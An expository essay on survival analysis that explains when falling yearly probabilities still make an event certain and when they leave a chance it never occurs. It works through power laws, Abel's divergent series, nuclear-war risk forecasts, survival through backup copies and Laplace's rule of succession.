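# Declining hazard rates and the chance that an event never occurs

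## When do yearly chances add up to certainty?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Actuaries apply it to deaths, engineers to the failure of machine parts, and sociologists to the length of marriages and strikes. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Forecasters of one-off events use it when they put the risk of a nuclear war at 1 percent a year, or give a yearly probability for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work people do).

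A forecaster may well think that the yearly probability of an event falls with every year in which it doesn't happen, since long failure is some evidence that the thing is hard. Yearly chances that keep shrinking forever can still add up to certainty, or they can leave a positive probability that the event never happens. The two kinds of forecast can look alike for decades, so intuition is a poor guide to which is which, but some old and fairly short mathematics can distinguish them.

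### Hazard and survival

Let T be the arrival time, the number of years from some agreed start until the event. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* interprets S(t) as either the probability that a single item still works at time t or the share of a large population of similar items that still work at that time. Only the first interpretation applies to a one-off event, so nobody can check S(t) by counting survivors.

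The table follows an imaginary event with a yearly probability of 20 percent in year 1 and half as much in each later year.

| Year | Yearly probability, given no event so far | Chance of the event in this year, as seen from the start | S: chance of no event by the year's end | Sum of yearly probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 72% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 3.6% | 68.4% | 35% |
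| 4 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.8% | 65.9% | 38.75% |

Each yearly probability assumes that the event has not happened in an earlier year. The 5 percent for year 3 applies only if years 1 and 2 pass without the event, which has a 72 percent chance, so the chance at the outset that the event happens in year 3 is 0.72 × 0.05, or 3.6 percent. Adding the yearly figures ignores this condition and gives a 38.75 percent chance within five years, when the correct figure is 34.1 percent. Over long periods, the sum can exceed 100 percent. At 1 percent a year, it reaches 200 percent after two centuries, but the correct figure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

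The hazard rate is the continuous-time version of the yearly chance. It is the chance that the event happens in a short interval, given that it has not happened before, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length goes to zero. Hazard rates can rise with time, as they do for parts that wear out, and *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* treats this as the usual case. Its examples of falling hazard rates are metals that harden through use and computer programs whose bugs are found early.

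### The criterion

How do hazards combine into survival? Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of his Princeton notes on generalized linear models, gives the standard derivation. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate. Over a short stretch dt, survival loses the fraction λ(t)dt of whatever is left, so that S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − λ(t)dt). The proportional rate at which S falls is therefore λ itself:

−d/dt ln S(t) = λ(t).

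Integrate both sides from 0 to t, use S(0) = 1, and the result is

S(t) = exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx.

The integral Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the risks from the start to time t. It can exceed one, so it is not a probability.

As t grows without bound, S(t) approaches a limit S(∞), because it never rises and never goes below zero. This limit is the chance that the event never occurs, and by the formula it equals exp(−Λ(∞)). The exponential of a finite number is positive, and it approaches zero only as the exponent goes to minus infinity, so the chance that the event never occurs is positive exactly when the cumulative hazard stays finite. A total hazard of 0.69 leaves a 50 percent chance that the event never occurs, a total of 3 leaves 5 percent, and a total of 10 leaves about one in 22,000. Medical statisticians build models on this relation. *Analysis of survival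 data with cure fraction and variable selection* describes one, the bounded cumulative hazard model, in which a total hazard of θ means that a fraction exp(−θ) of patients, called the cure rate, never suffer the event.

Some textbooks exclude hazards with a finite total. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* requires every hazard function to integrate to infinity and every survival function to fall to zero. This is a convention for lifetimes, which all end, and isn't evidence that other events must happen. Rodríguez drops the requirement in a short note on people who never marry and workers who never leave their jobs. When S(∞) is positive, the probabilities of all possible arrival times total less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the event never occurs. Statisticians call such a distribution defective, or improper.

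A model can contain a defective distribution without stating it. One example is the Hawkes process, a common model of aftershocks in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of further earthquakes. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (Aigner and Chavez-Demoulin, 2020) treats this extra rate as the hazard rate for a follow-on event. The model requires the extra rate to integrate to less than one, since otherwise the number of earthquakes could grow without limit. This keeps the cumulative hazard below one, which makes the waiting time defective. The paper gives the chance that the follow-on event never happens as more than 63 percent, but this is a mistake. Under its own formula, that chance must exceed exp(−1), or about 37 percent, and 63 percent is the upper limit on the chance that the event does happen.

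An event may also come about by several routes. If the routes are independent, their hazards add and their survival functions multiply. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of methods for diseases with more than one cause of failure, gives the overall cured fraction in such a model as the product of the limiting survival probabilities for the separate causes. A single route with an infinite cumulative hazard therefore makes the product zero and the event certain, even if the hazard of every other route quickly falls to zero.

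### The proof in yearly steps

Forecasts usually use yearly probabilities, so the exponential formula needs a small correction. A year with probability h adds −ln(1 − h) to the cumulative hazard, which is slightly more than h. It adds 0.01005 when h is 1 percent and 0.223 when h is 20 percent. The criterion still holds for yearly probabilities, and proving it in that form takes little more than school algebra.

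Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the yearly probabilities, each at least zero and below one. To pass n years without the event, the world has to pass each of them in turn:

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

S(n) has a positive limit exactly when the sum Hₙ = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ stays bounded as n grows.

Suppose that the sum Hₙ grows without bound. For every number x, 1 − x is at most exp(−x), because the straight line touches the curve at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this to each factor and multiplying gives S(n) ≤ exp(−Hₙ). As Hₙ grows, the right-hand side goes to zero, so S(n) does too, and the event is certain to occur eventually.

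Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Each year multiplies the survival probability S by (1 − h), so S falls by h times its current value, which is at most h because S is at most 1. After n years the total loss is at most Hₙ, so S(n) ≥ 1 − Hₙ. If the yearly probabilities sum to less than one, the chance that the event never occurs is therefore positive. If they sum to one or more, this bound is not enough on its own, but because the sum is finite, there is some year N after which the remaining probabilities sum to less than one half. By the same inequality, a world that reaches year N without the event has at least an even chance of never seeing it. The chance that the event never occurs is therefore at least S(N)/2. This is positive because S(N) is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which requires every h to be below one, since a single year in which the event is certain would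 make S(N) zero.

*Math 242 Notes 12* (2021), a set of course notes on infinite products, proves the same theorem differently. Because (1 − h)(1 + h) is at most 1, S(n) is at most 1 divided by the product of the terms (1 + h). That product is at least as large as the sum of the h, so S(n) is also at most 1 divided by that sum. This is enough to prove the criterion, but the bound is much looser than the exponential one. When the yearly probabilities total 5, it caps the chance that the event never occurs at 20 percent, while the exponential bound caps it at 0.7 percent. Mathematicians say a product "diverges" when it shrinks to zero, so a convergent product here means a positive chance that the event never occurs.

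The two inequalities in the proof are useful in their own right. With H for the sum of all the yearly probabilities,

1 − H ≤ chance of never ≤ exp(−H).

If the halving in the table continues forever, H is 40 percent, so the chance that the event never occurs is between 60 and 67 percent. Multiplying out the yearly chances gives 65.0 percent. The bounds are very close when H is small, such as 90 and 90.5 percent when H is 10 percent. Once H reaches one, the lower bound is no longer useful, and no better one can be found from the total alone. A total of one could come from one year at 99.9 percent and another at 0.1 percent, which leaves almost no chance that the event never occurs, or from many thousands of tiny yearly chances, which leave a chance of nearly 37 percent. Multiplying out the early years, which usually have the largest probabilities, and applying the bounds only to the later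 years gives a narrower range. After five years of the table, S is 65.86 percent and the remaining yearly probabilities total 1.25 percent, so the chance that the event never occurs is between 65.03 and 65.04 percent.

### Why the yearly probability must fall to zero, and why that is not enough

If an event has the same chance of happening every year, however small, the yearly chances add up to infinity. At 1 percent a year, the chance of no event is 37 percent after a century, 0.7 percent after five centuries and about one in 23,000 after a millennium. The event is certain only in the sense that the chance it has not yet happened approaches zero over time. With a constant hazard, the time already passed without the event does not affect its chance of happening in the next year. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* calls this the memoryless property, and notes that only the exponential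 distribution has it in continuous time and only the geometric distribution in discrete steps.

The event is also certain to happen eventually if the yearly probability declines towards a positive floor. If that probability never drops below some c greater than zero, then S(n), the chance of no event in n years, is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which goes to zero. A forecast that starts at 5 percent a year and declines towards 0.1 percent therefore still implies that the event will eventually happen. It may take a very long time, because at 0.1 percent a year the remaining chance of no event takes about 693 years to halve.

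*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) gives nuclear war a starting probability and an annual reduction factor. If the reduction factor is constant, the eventual probability of war is below one whatever the starting point. If there is no reduction, the eventual probability is one. It is also one if the proportion by which the risk falls itself decreases at a constant rate. The criterion explains why when it is applied to the reductions instead of the risks. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 10 percent in the first year, then by 9 percent, then by 8.1 percent, each cut is nine tenths the size of the one before. The cuts have a finite sum, so the product of the fractions of risk that remain after each cut has a positive limit, and the yearly risk never gets below about 0.36 percent. War is therefore certain eventually, even though the risk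 falls every year. With a constant cut of 10 percent a year from the same starting point, the yearly risks total only 10 percent, so the chance that war never comes is at least 90 percent.

A steadily declining yearly probability must fall towards zero to leave any chance that the event never occurs, but this is not sufficient. The Weibull distribution, a standard model for lifetimes, has the cumulative hazard (λt)^κ, with a scale parameter λ and a shape parameter κ. For any κ below one, the hazard rate falls towards zero. Take κ = ½ and λ = 1/100 per year, so that the cumulative hazard is the square root of t/100. At years 100, 400 and 10,000, the hazard rate is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year, and the chance that the event has not yet occurred is 37 percent, 13.5 percent and one in 22,000. Because the square root of t grows without limit, that chance falls towards zero and the event is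 certain to occur eventually. Whether an event is certain depends on how fast its hazard rate falls, and the dividing line is close to rates that shrink in proportion to 1/t.

### An infinite expected wait

An event can be certain to happen even if its expected waiting time is infinite. Rodríguez shows, by integrating by parts, that the mean waiting time is the area under the survival function. In the yearly version, each further year adds one year to the wait with the probability that the wait lasts that long, so the mean is the sum of S(n) from n = 0 onwards. The event is certain as long as S(t) tends to zero, but the mean is finite only if S(t) falls fast enough for the area under it to be finite, which is a stronger condition.

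The Weibull example meets both conditions. Its mean wait is 200 years and its median is about 48. The function S(t) = 1/√(1 + t), with t in years, also goes to zero, so the event is certain. But the area under it up to time t is 2√(1 + t) − 2, which grows without limit, so the expected wait is infinite. The median wait is still only three years, and there is a 90 percent chance that the event comes within 99 years. The mean is infinite only because there is a small chance of extremely long waits.

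If there is a positive chance that the event never occurs, and never counts as an infinite wait, then the mean waiting time is infinite. This is because S(t) stays above a fixed positive level, so the area under it, which equals the mean, is infinite. Rodríguez prefers to call the mean undefined, because there is no arrival time to average when the event never occurs. Under either convention, a forecaster cannot tell from an infinite mean whether the event is certain.

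The median, the date by which the event has happened with probability one half, still exists as long as the chance that the event never happens is below one half. In Rodríguez's example, we can state the age by which half the population has married even though some people never marry. In the table, the chance that the event never happens exceeds one half, so there is no median, but lower percentiles still exist. The probability that the event has happened passes 25 percent during year 2.

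Some forecasters will want an average anyway, and they can get one by conditioning on the event's happening at some time. Rodríguez gives the conditional survival function as

S*(t) = (S(t) − S(∞)) / (1 − S(∞)),

which starts at 1, falls to zero, and has a median like any ordinary distribution. Its mean can be finite too. For the event in the table, given that it happens at all, the chance that it happens in year 1 is 57 percent, and the mean year of arrival is 1.8. The same forecast thus has no median on one reading and a median in year 1 on the other. Nothing is wrong with either statement, but a reader who mixes them up will go badly astray. If a forecaster puts the chance of never at 40 percent, the date by which the event has happened with probability one half is the date by which five sixths of the conditional probability has already gone by. "The median is 2050" can therefore describe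 quite different beliefs, and it needs the rider "if it ever happens" whenever that is what the forecaster means.

Conditioning also changes the hazard rate, which Rodríguez notes is always higher for those who will eventually experience the event than for everybody. In the table, the yearly probabilities given that the event happens at some time are 57, 53, 52, 51 and 50 percent over the five years, while the unconditional ones halve each year from 20 to 1.25 percent. Nearly all of the decline in the forecaster's unconditional figure therefore comes from her growing probability, as years pass without the event, that it will never happen.

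### How continued failure raises the credence in never

The growth of that share follows from the definition of conditional probability. A world where the event never happens is also a world where it has not happened by time t, so the probability of both together is just S(∞). Divide by the probability of no event by t:

P(never, given none by t) = S(∞) / S(t).

As t grows, S(t) falls towards S(∞), and if S(∞) is positive the ratio rises towards one. In the table, the credence that the event will never occur starts at 65 percent and rises to 81 percent after one year without the event, 90 percent after two, 95 percent after three and nearly 99 percent after five. The ratio also equals exp(−(Λ(∞) − Λ(t))), so a forecaster can calculate this credence from the remaining hazard alone, and she is nearly certain the event will never occur when little hazard remains.

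Cancer researchers use the formula to decide when to regard a patient as cured. Jakobsen, Andersson and colleagues (2020), in *On estimating the time to statistical cure*, write it as π/R(t), where R(t) is the relative survival (the patients' survival divided by that of comparable people in the general population) and π is the cure proportion, the level at which R(t) flattens out. Researchers have placed the "cure point" where this probability passes a threshold such as 95 percent, which the event in the table would reach after three years. Jakobsen and colleagues consider the measure intuitive but hard to compute, because it requires an accurate estimate of π and cure models may estimate π with a large bias. The problem is worse for a one-off event, because there are no earlier cases from which to estimate S(∞) and the forecaster has to assume a value.

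The forecaster's credence in never climbs towards one through ordinary updating. She starts at 65 percent and gives a 68.4 percent chance to three quiet years. Her credence rises to 95 percent if those years are quiet and falls to zero if the event occurs, so the average of the two, weighted by their initial chances, is still 65 percent. A small initial credence in never does not grow large quickly. Someone who starts at 1 percent reaches even odds only when S(t) has fallen to 2 percent, which means the event has not occurred for a period she initially gave a one-in-fifty chance of staying quiet.

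If a forecaster's S(∞) is zero, the numerator of the ratio is zero, so her probability that the event will never happen stays at zero however long it fails to occur. She may keep lowering her yearly probability and push the expected date out by centuries, but she will remain certain that the event is coming. Suppose a colleague started with a 1 percent chance that the event would never happen, and their survival functions agree closely until they fall to about 1.05 percent. At that point the colleague is 95 percent sure that it will never happen, while the first forecaster is still certain that it will.

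## How fast must the yearly probability fall?

Whether a forecaster's S(∞) is zero or positive depends only on how fast her hazard rate declines in the long run. Any finite number of years adds a finite amount to the cumulative hazard, so she can revise her figures for the next century without changing whether the event is bound to happen eventually, as long as she doesn't make it certain in some year. Doubling every hazard rate doubles the cumulative hazard and so squares the chance that the event never occurs, but if that chance was positive, it stays positive.

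### Power laws and exponential decline

Take a hazard rate of c/t^p, with t in years and the clock starting at t = 1. The constant c is the hazard rate at the start, and p sets how steeply it falls. Integrating from 1 to t gives

Λ(t) = c(1 − t^(1−p)) / (p − 1) for p ≠ 1, and Λ(t) = c ln t for p = 1.

If p is below one, t^(1−p) grows without limit and so does the cumulative hazard. The logarithm also grows without limit, so the event is certain at p = 1 as well. If p is above one, t^(1−p) shrinks to zero and the total settles at c/(p − 1), which leaves

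chance of never = exp(−c/(p − 1)).

A hazard rate of c/t^p adds up to a finite total only if p is greater than 1. When p = 1, the rate at year 200 is half the rate at year 100, but the stretch from 200 to 400 is twice as long as the stretch from 100 to 200, so both stretches add the same amount, c ln 2. Every later doubling of t adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. For other values of p, each doubling adds 2^(1−p) times as much as the one before. That factor is one half for p = 2 and about 0.93 for p = 1.1. It is below one whenever p is above 1, so the amounts form a geometric series with a finite sum.

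Exponential decline is much faster. If the hazard rate starts at h₀ and decays at a rate d, so that it equals h₀ exp(−dt) after t years, the cumulative hazard is (h₀/d)(1 − exp(−dt)). This approaches h₀/d, and

chance of never = exp(−h₀/d).

Any positive decay rate leaves some chance that the event never occurs. Medical statisticians call this curve the defective Gompertz distribution. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) gives the same limit for the share of patients a treatment cures, and credits the two-parameter model to Cantor and Shuster (1992).

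Every hazard rate in the table stands at 10 percent a year at t = 1.

| Hazard rate | Total hazard | No event by t = 10 | by t = 100 | by t = 1,000 | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (constant) | infinite | 41% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/√t | infinite | 65% | 17% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.1/t | infinite | 79% | 63% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1/t^1.1 | 1 | 81% | 69% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1/t² | 0.1 | 91.4% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
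| exponential decline, d = 10% a year | 1 | 55% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| exponential decline, d = 1% a year | 10 | 42% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

If the hazard rate declines exponentially at 1 percent a year, the chance that the event never occurs is positive but negligible, at about one in 22,000. If the hazard rate is 0.1/t, the event is certain to occur eventually, but it can take an extremely long time, with an even chance that a thousand years pass without it.

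The power-law hazard rate 0.1/t^1.1 and a hazard rate that declines exponentially by 10 percent a year both total one over all time, so each leaves a 37 percent chance that the event never happens. By t = 100, almost none of the exponential curve's total remains, while the power law still has 63 percent of its total to come. If the event has not happened by then, a forecaster using the exponential curve should be more than 99.99 percent sure that it never will, but one using the power law should be only 53 percent sure.

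### Two forecasts that start at 10 percent

The same contrast appears in yearly forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of some event at 10 percent in the first year. One lowers her figure by a tenth every year, which gives the geometric sequence 10, 9, 8.1 percent and so on. The other uses the harmonic sequence 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on. Their forecasts for year 2 are 9.0 and 9.1 percent, a difference too small for anyone to defend on the evidence.

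The harmonic forecast is easy to multiply out, because the chance of passing n years without the event is

(9/10) × (10/11) × (11/12) × … × ((n + 8)/(n + 9)) = 9/(n + 9).

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains goes to zero as n grows, so the event is certain.

In the geometric forecast, the yearly probabilities total 0.1/(1 − 0.9), which is exactly one. The bound exp(−H) from the criterion caps the chance of never at 36.8 percent, and multiplying out the factors gives 35.8 percent. (The formula exp(−h₀/d) would give a slightly different figure, since it treats the hazard rate as falling continuously within each year.)

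| Year | Geometric: yearly probability | Harmonic: yearly probability | Geometric: no event so far | Harmonic: no event so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 9.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 7.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 50.9% | 47.4% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 1.7% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.9% | 35.8% | 8.3% |
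| limit | 0 | 0 | 35.8% | 0 |

The harmonic and geometric forecasters differ by only 3.5 percentage points on the chance that the event doesn't happen in the first ten years. But if it still hasn't happened after a hundred years, the harmonic forecaster gives it a 48 percent chance of happening in the next century, while the geometric forecaster gives it about a one in 38,000 chance of ever happening.

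The difference comes from the size of the yearly cuts. The geometric forecaster always cuts the probability by 10 percent, while the harmonic forecaster cuts it by 1/11 after year 1, by 1/12 after year 2, and by about 1 percent around year 90. More generally, if the cut in year n is about k/n, the yearly probability falls roughly as 1/n^k. The cuts can therefore shrink over time and still leave a chance that the event never occurs, as long as k is above one. In year 100, a 2/n schedule cuts the probability by 2 percent and a 1/n schedule cuts it by 1 percent, but only the 2/n schedule leaves a chance that the event never occurs.

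### Why no formula marks the border

There is still a gap between 1/t and 1/t^p with p just above one, and mathematicians once hoped that 1/t would be the exact border. In 1827 L. Olivier claimed that a series with steadily decreasing terms has a finite sum exactly when n times its nth term goes to zero (Niculescu and Prăjitură, 2012, *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series*). A year later, Niels Henrik Abel showed that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

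If the yearly probability never rises, there can be a chance that the event never occurs only if n·hₙ tends to zero, where hₙ is the probability in year n. Such a chance requires the yearly probabilities to have a finite sum. Every year between n/2 and n has a probability of at least hₙ, so those years together add at least n·hₙ/2 to the sum. If the sum is finite, the amount added by later and later stretches must shrink to zero, and so must n·hₙ. A forecast that stays above 1/(100n) in every year n fails this test, even though its yearly probability looks tiny.

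A series can pass this test and still have an infinite sum. Abel's counterexample was the series 1/(n ln n). Multiplying its terms by n gives 1/ln n, which goes to zero, but the sum is infinite because of how much each doubling of time adds. Under a hazard rate of c/(t ln t), the doubling from 2^k to 2^(k+1) years adds c ln((k + 1)/k), or about c/k, to the total hazard. These amounts shrink like the terms of the harmonic series, so their total is infinite. If the hazard rate is c/(t (ln t)^q), the kth doubling adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/k^q, so the total is finite exactly when q is above one.

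On this scale, whether the event is certain to happen eventually makes very little difference over any waiting time that people could care about. Suppose the wait starts at t = e, where ln t is one, and c is 0.1. With q = 1, the event is certain, but the chance that it has not happened is still 77 percent after a million years and takes about 10⁴⁴⁵ years to fall to one half. With q = 1.1, the chance that it has not happened after a million years is 79 percent, and the chance that it never happens is 37 percent.

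Repeating the step gives c/(t ln t ln ln t). The kth doubling then adds roughly c/(k ln k). These terms form Abel's series, which diverges, so the event is certain. Raising the last factor, ln ln t, to a power above one makes the total finite. Niculescu and Prăjitură trace this endless scale of logarithms to De Morgan and Bertrand, and draw on a book by G. H. Hardy to show how slowly its sums grow. The sum of 1/(n ln n (ln ln n)²) is 38.43, but the number of terms needed to get its first two decimals right has more than 10⁸⁶ digits.

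No formula further along the scale is the true border either. Abel proved this by showing how to turn any series with an infinite sum into a slower one that also has an infinite sum. Applied to forecasts, his method divides each year's probability by the running total of the original probabilities up to and including that year. The running total grows without limit, so the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones falls toward zero. The new probabilities still add up to infinity. After any given year, the running total eventually reaches at least double its value in that year. Over that period, the old probabilities add at least half of the final total, and each is divided by no more than that total, so the new probabilities add at least one half. This happens infinitely often, so their sum is infinite.

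The recipe turns a constant yearly probability into 1/n and 1/n into roughly 1/(n ln n), and repeating it gives probabilities whose sums diverge ever more slowly. Even the complete scale does not mark a boundary between infinite and finite sums. Niculescu and Prăjitură report that Paul du Bois-Reymond showed that for any sequence of ever slower divergent series, another series diverges more slowly than all of them. Likewise, for every series with a finite sum, there is a slower one whose sum is also finite.

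In practice, forecasters can nearly always tell whether an event is certain to occur eventually by comparing its hazard rate with a power of 1/t. If the hazard rate eventually stays above some positive multiple of 1/t, the event is certain. If it eventually stays below some multiple of 1/t^p, with p above one, there is a chance the event never occurs. The logarithmic cases matter mainly because they show that a rule of thumb such as "falls faster than 1/t" can fail.

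Olivier's test also requires a steady decline, which a risk concentrated in crises may not show. Niculescu and Prăjitură give a series whose terms are (ln n)/n when n is a square number and 1/n² otherwise. In the square years, n times the term grows without limit, yet the sum is finite because square numbers become so rare. T. Šalát and V. Toma proved in 2003 that, even without a steady decline, a finite sum means that n times the term tends to zero outside a set of years whose share of all years falls towards zero. A forecaster who expects ever rarer crises can therefore give the event some chance of never occurring, even if the risk in each crisis is higher than the 1/n rule would allow.

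### Declining hazards in standard lifetime models

Several distributions that statisticians use for lifetimes have a hazard rate that falls, at least eventually, but they all imply that the event is certain to occur.

A Weibull hazard rate with a shape parameter κ below one falls as a power law with p = 1 − κ. Because κ is positive, p is always below one, so the event is certain to occur eventually.

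In the log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The hazard rate rises, peaks and then declines. For very large t, it is close to (ln t)/(σ²t), where σ is the spread of the bell curve. This exceeds 1/t by a growing factor, so the hazard rate's total over all time is infinite.

The Pareto distribution has a hazard rate of c/t. Among hazard rates that fall as a power of t, 1/t is the fastest decline that still makes the event certain to occur eventually, and the Pareto survival function falls as 1/t^c. The harmonic forecast above is a yearly version with c equal to one. Pareto waiting times are the mathematical basis of Lindy's law, the claim that a thing's expected remaining life is proportional to its age.

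The Weibull, log-normal and Pareto distributions are not defective, meaning that each gives the event a probability of 1 of happening eventually. Someone who fits one of these curves to a one-off event has therefore assumed, before looking at any evidence, that the event will happen.

The Gompertz family allows the event to be either certain or avoidable. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) gives the hazard rate as μ exp(αt). The event is certain if α is positive, because the hazard rate grows, while a negative α makes the survival function level off at exp(μ/α). A statistician can therefore estimate α and use its sign to infer whether some patients will never have the event. But the data cover a limited period, and the inference requires extrapolating the formula to infinity. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* notes that defective models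 of this kind get the cured fraction solely from the limiting tail of the distribution, so the estimate depends on the assumption that exponential decline continues. The family also contains only constant, growing and exponentially falling hazard rates, and no power laws, so a fit with negative α cannot distinguish exponential decline from the much slower decline of 1/t.

### Nuclear war under a falling annual risk

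In *Nuclear War*, Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, argues that nuclear deterrence must eventually fail. He compares it to Russian roulette played with a many-chambered gun. Someone who plays once a day with 600 chambers has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month, and adding chambers only delays the death. In his comparison, every small war, false alert and stray missile is a pull of the trigger. American systems alone produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman concludes that over a century these small risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable", and that cutting the arsenals in half would not change this.

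A constant yearly risk makes war certain in the long run, and halving that risk once only doubles the expected wait. But the claim about one century depends on the size of the risk. A 95 percent chance of war within a hundred years requires a yearly risk of about 3 percent, and Hellman gives no yearly figure.

Hellman is right that halving the risk of war once is not enough, but his argument leaves out the case Avenhaus and colleagues studied, in which the risk keeps falling by the same proportion. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every fifty years, the chance that war never comes is about 48 percent, even though the risk never reaches zero.

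Avenhaus and colleagues also compare the effects of the starting probability and the reduction factor, and stress the importance of the reduction. If the risk starts at h and falls by a fraction r each year, the yearly risks add up to h/r. A starting risk of 1 percent and a cut of 1 percent a year leave about a 37 percent chance that war never comes. Either halving the starting risk or doubling the yearly cut raises this to 61 percent. But if the risk is never cut, the chance that war never comes is zero for any starting risk above zero.

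The disagreement is about whether the risk can keep falling. Hellman argues that even abolishing all nuclear weapons would not remove the danger, because people will always know how to build them and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. If this knowledge keeps the yearly risk above some fixed minimum greater than zero, war is certain eventually. But if the risk stayed at a minimum of one in a million a year, the chance of continued peace would take about 693,000 years to fall to one half. A minimum that low would make war "inevitable" in the mathematical sense but would not support Hellman's claim about the coming century.

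### Survival through backup copies

Power-law hazards can also come from deliberate planning. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) ask in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* how an entity could have a chance of surviving forever if each copy of it has a fixed probability μ of destruction in every period. With N independent copies, the chance of losing all of them in one period is μ^N. They assume the survivors quickly replace any lost copy. If the number of copies is fixed, the hazard is constant and the entity is certain to perish eventually, so the number of copies has to grow.

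Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth is enough. If the number of copies at time t is the logarithm of t to some base a, the chance of losing them all is

μ^(log_a t) = t^(−p), with p = ln(1/μ)/ln a.

This is a power law, and p is greater than one exactly when the base a is less than 1/μ. Adding a copy each time the elapsed time has multiplied by a therefore works if a is less than 1/μ and fails otherwise.

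Suppose that μ is 10 percent and the entity starts with one copy. If it adds a copy whenever its age grows tenfold, it has one copy for periods 1 to 9, two for periods 10 to 99 and three for periods 100 to 999. The hazards in these stages total 9 × 0.1, 90 × 0.01 and 900 × 0.001. Each total is 0.9, as it is for every later stage, so the hazards sum to infinity and the entity is certain to perish. If it instead adds a copy whenever its age triples, the hazards in successive stages total 0.2, 0.06, 0.018 and so on, each three tenths of the one before. Multiplying the survival probabilities for all periods gives a 74 percent chance that it survives forever. After a million periods, the entity has 7 copies under the first schedule and 13 under the second. Its chance of lasting that long under the first schedule is below half a percent.

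There is no slowest schedule that works, for the same reason that no formula marks the border. Sandberg and Armstrong note that an entity on any successful schedule can wait one period longer before its next increase and still have a positive chance of surviving forever.

They also consider a risk to each copy that falls as k/t^α. If α is above one, a single copy has a chance of surviving forever. If α is exactly one, one backup is enough, because the probability of losing both copies in the same period is proportional to 1/t². For α below one, they conclude that the number of copies still has to grow with the logarithm of time. But if the entity keeps replacing lost copies every period, any fixed number of copies above 1/α is enough, because the chance of losing N copies at once is proportional to 1/t^(αN). With α = ½, three copies are enough.

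All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. If a fixed fraction of the copies always fail together while the rest remain independent, the entity needs only a constant multiple of the original number, which still grows logarithmically. But extra copies do not reduce the hazard from a danger that hits every copy at once, and if that hazard does not fall towards zero, the entity cannot survive forever. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common-mode risks to dominate in reality. The last of these risks may be physical, since matter might eventually become too unstable to store information.

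## Does the rule of succession leave room for never?

The harmonic forecaster above, who gave an event a chance of 1/10, then 1/11, then 1/12, could have used Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from 1774. The rule gives a trial that follows n failures and no successes a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, so her forecasts match those of someone who had already seen eight failures before the first one. Forecasters still use the rule to estimate base rates. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) mentions that the forecasting group Samotsvety applied it to the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

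### Where 1/(n + 2) comes from

Laplace's model has a chance of success θ that is unknown but the same in every trial, and the trials are independent once θ is fixed. Before the first trial, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the rule for any mixture of successes and failures. For an unbroken run of failures, two integrals are enough:

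P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

P(n failures, then a success) = ∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(n + 2). The true chance θ never changes in this model, but the forecaster's estimate falls because each failure makes higher values of θ less probable.

If every earlier trial has failed, the rule gives a chance of success of 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. These chances have an infinite sum, so by the criterion eventual success is certain. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the same answer, since the chance that the first n trials all fail is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…(n/(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows.

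Past failures don't change this. After n of them, the chance that the next z trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), which goes to zero as z grows. It is one half when z is n + 1, so someone who has seen 1,000 failures gives even odds to at least one success in the next 1,001 trials. After 500 failures, she is more than 99 percent sure that θ is below 1 percent, but she is still certain that it isn't zero, and so that a success will eventually come.

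### "Never" as a general law

Saying that an event will never happen means that every future trial will fail. Philosophers call this kind of claim a universal generalisation, and their stock example is "all ravens are black". Laplace's rule assigns probability zero to every such claim about an endless series of trials.

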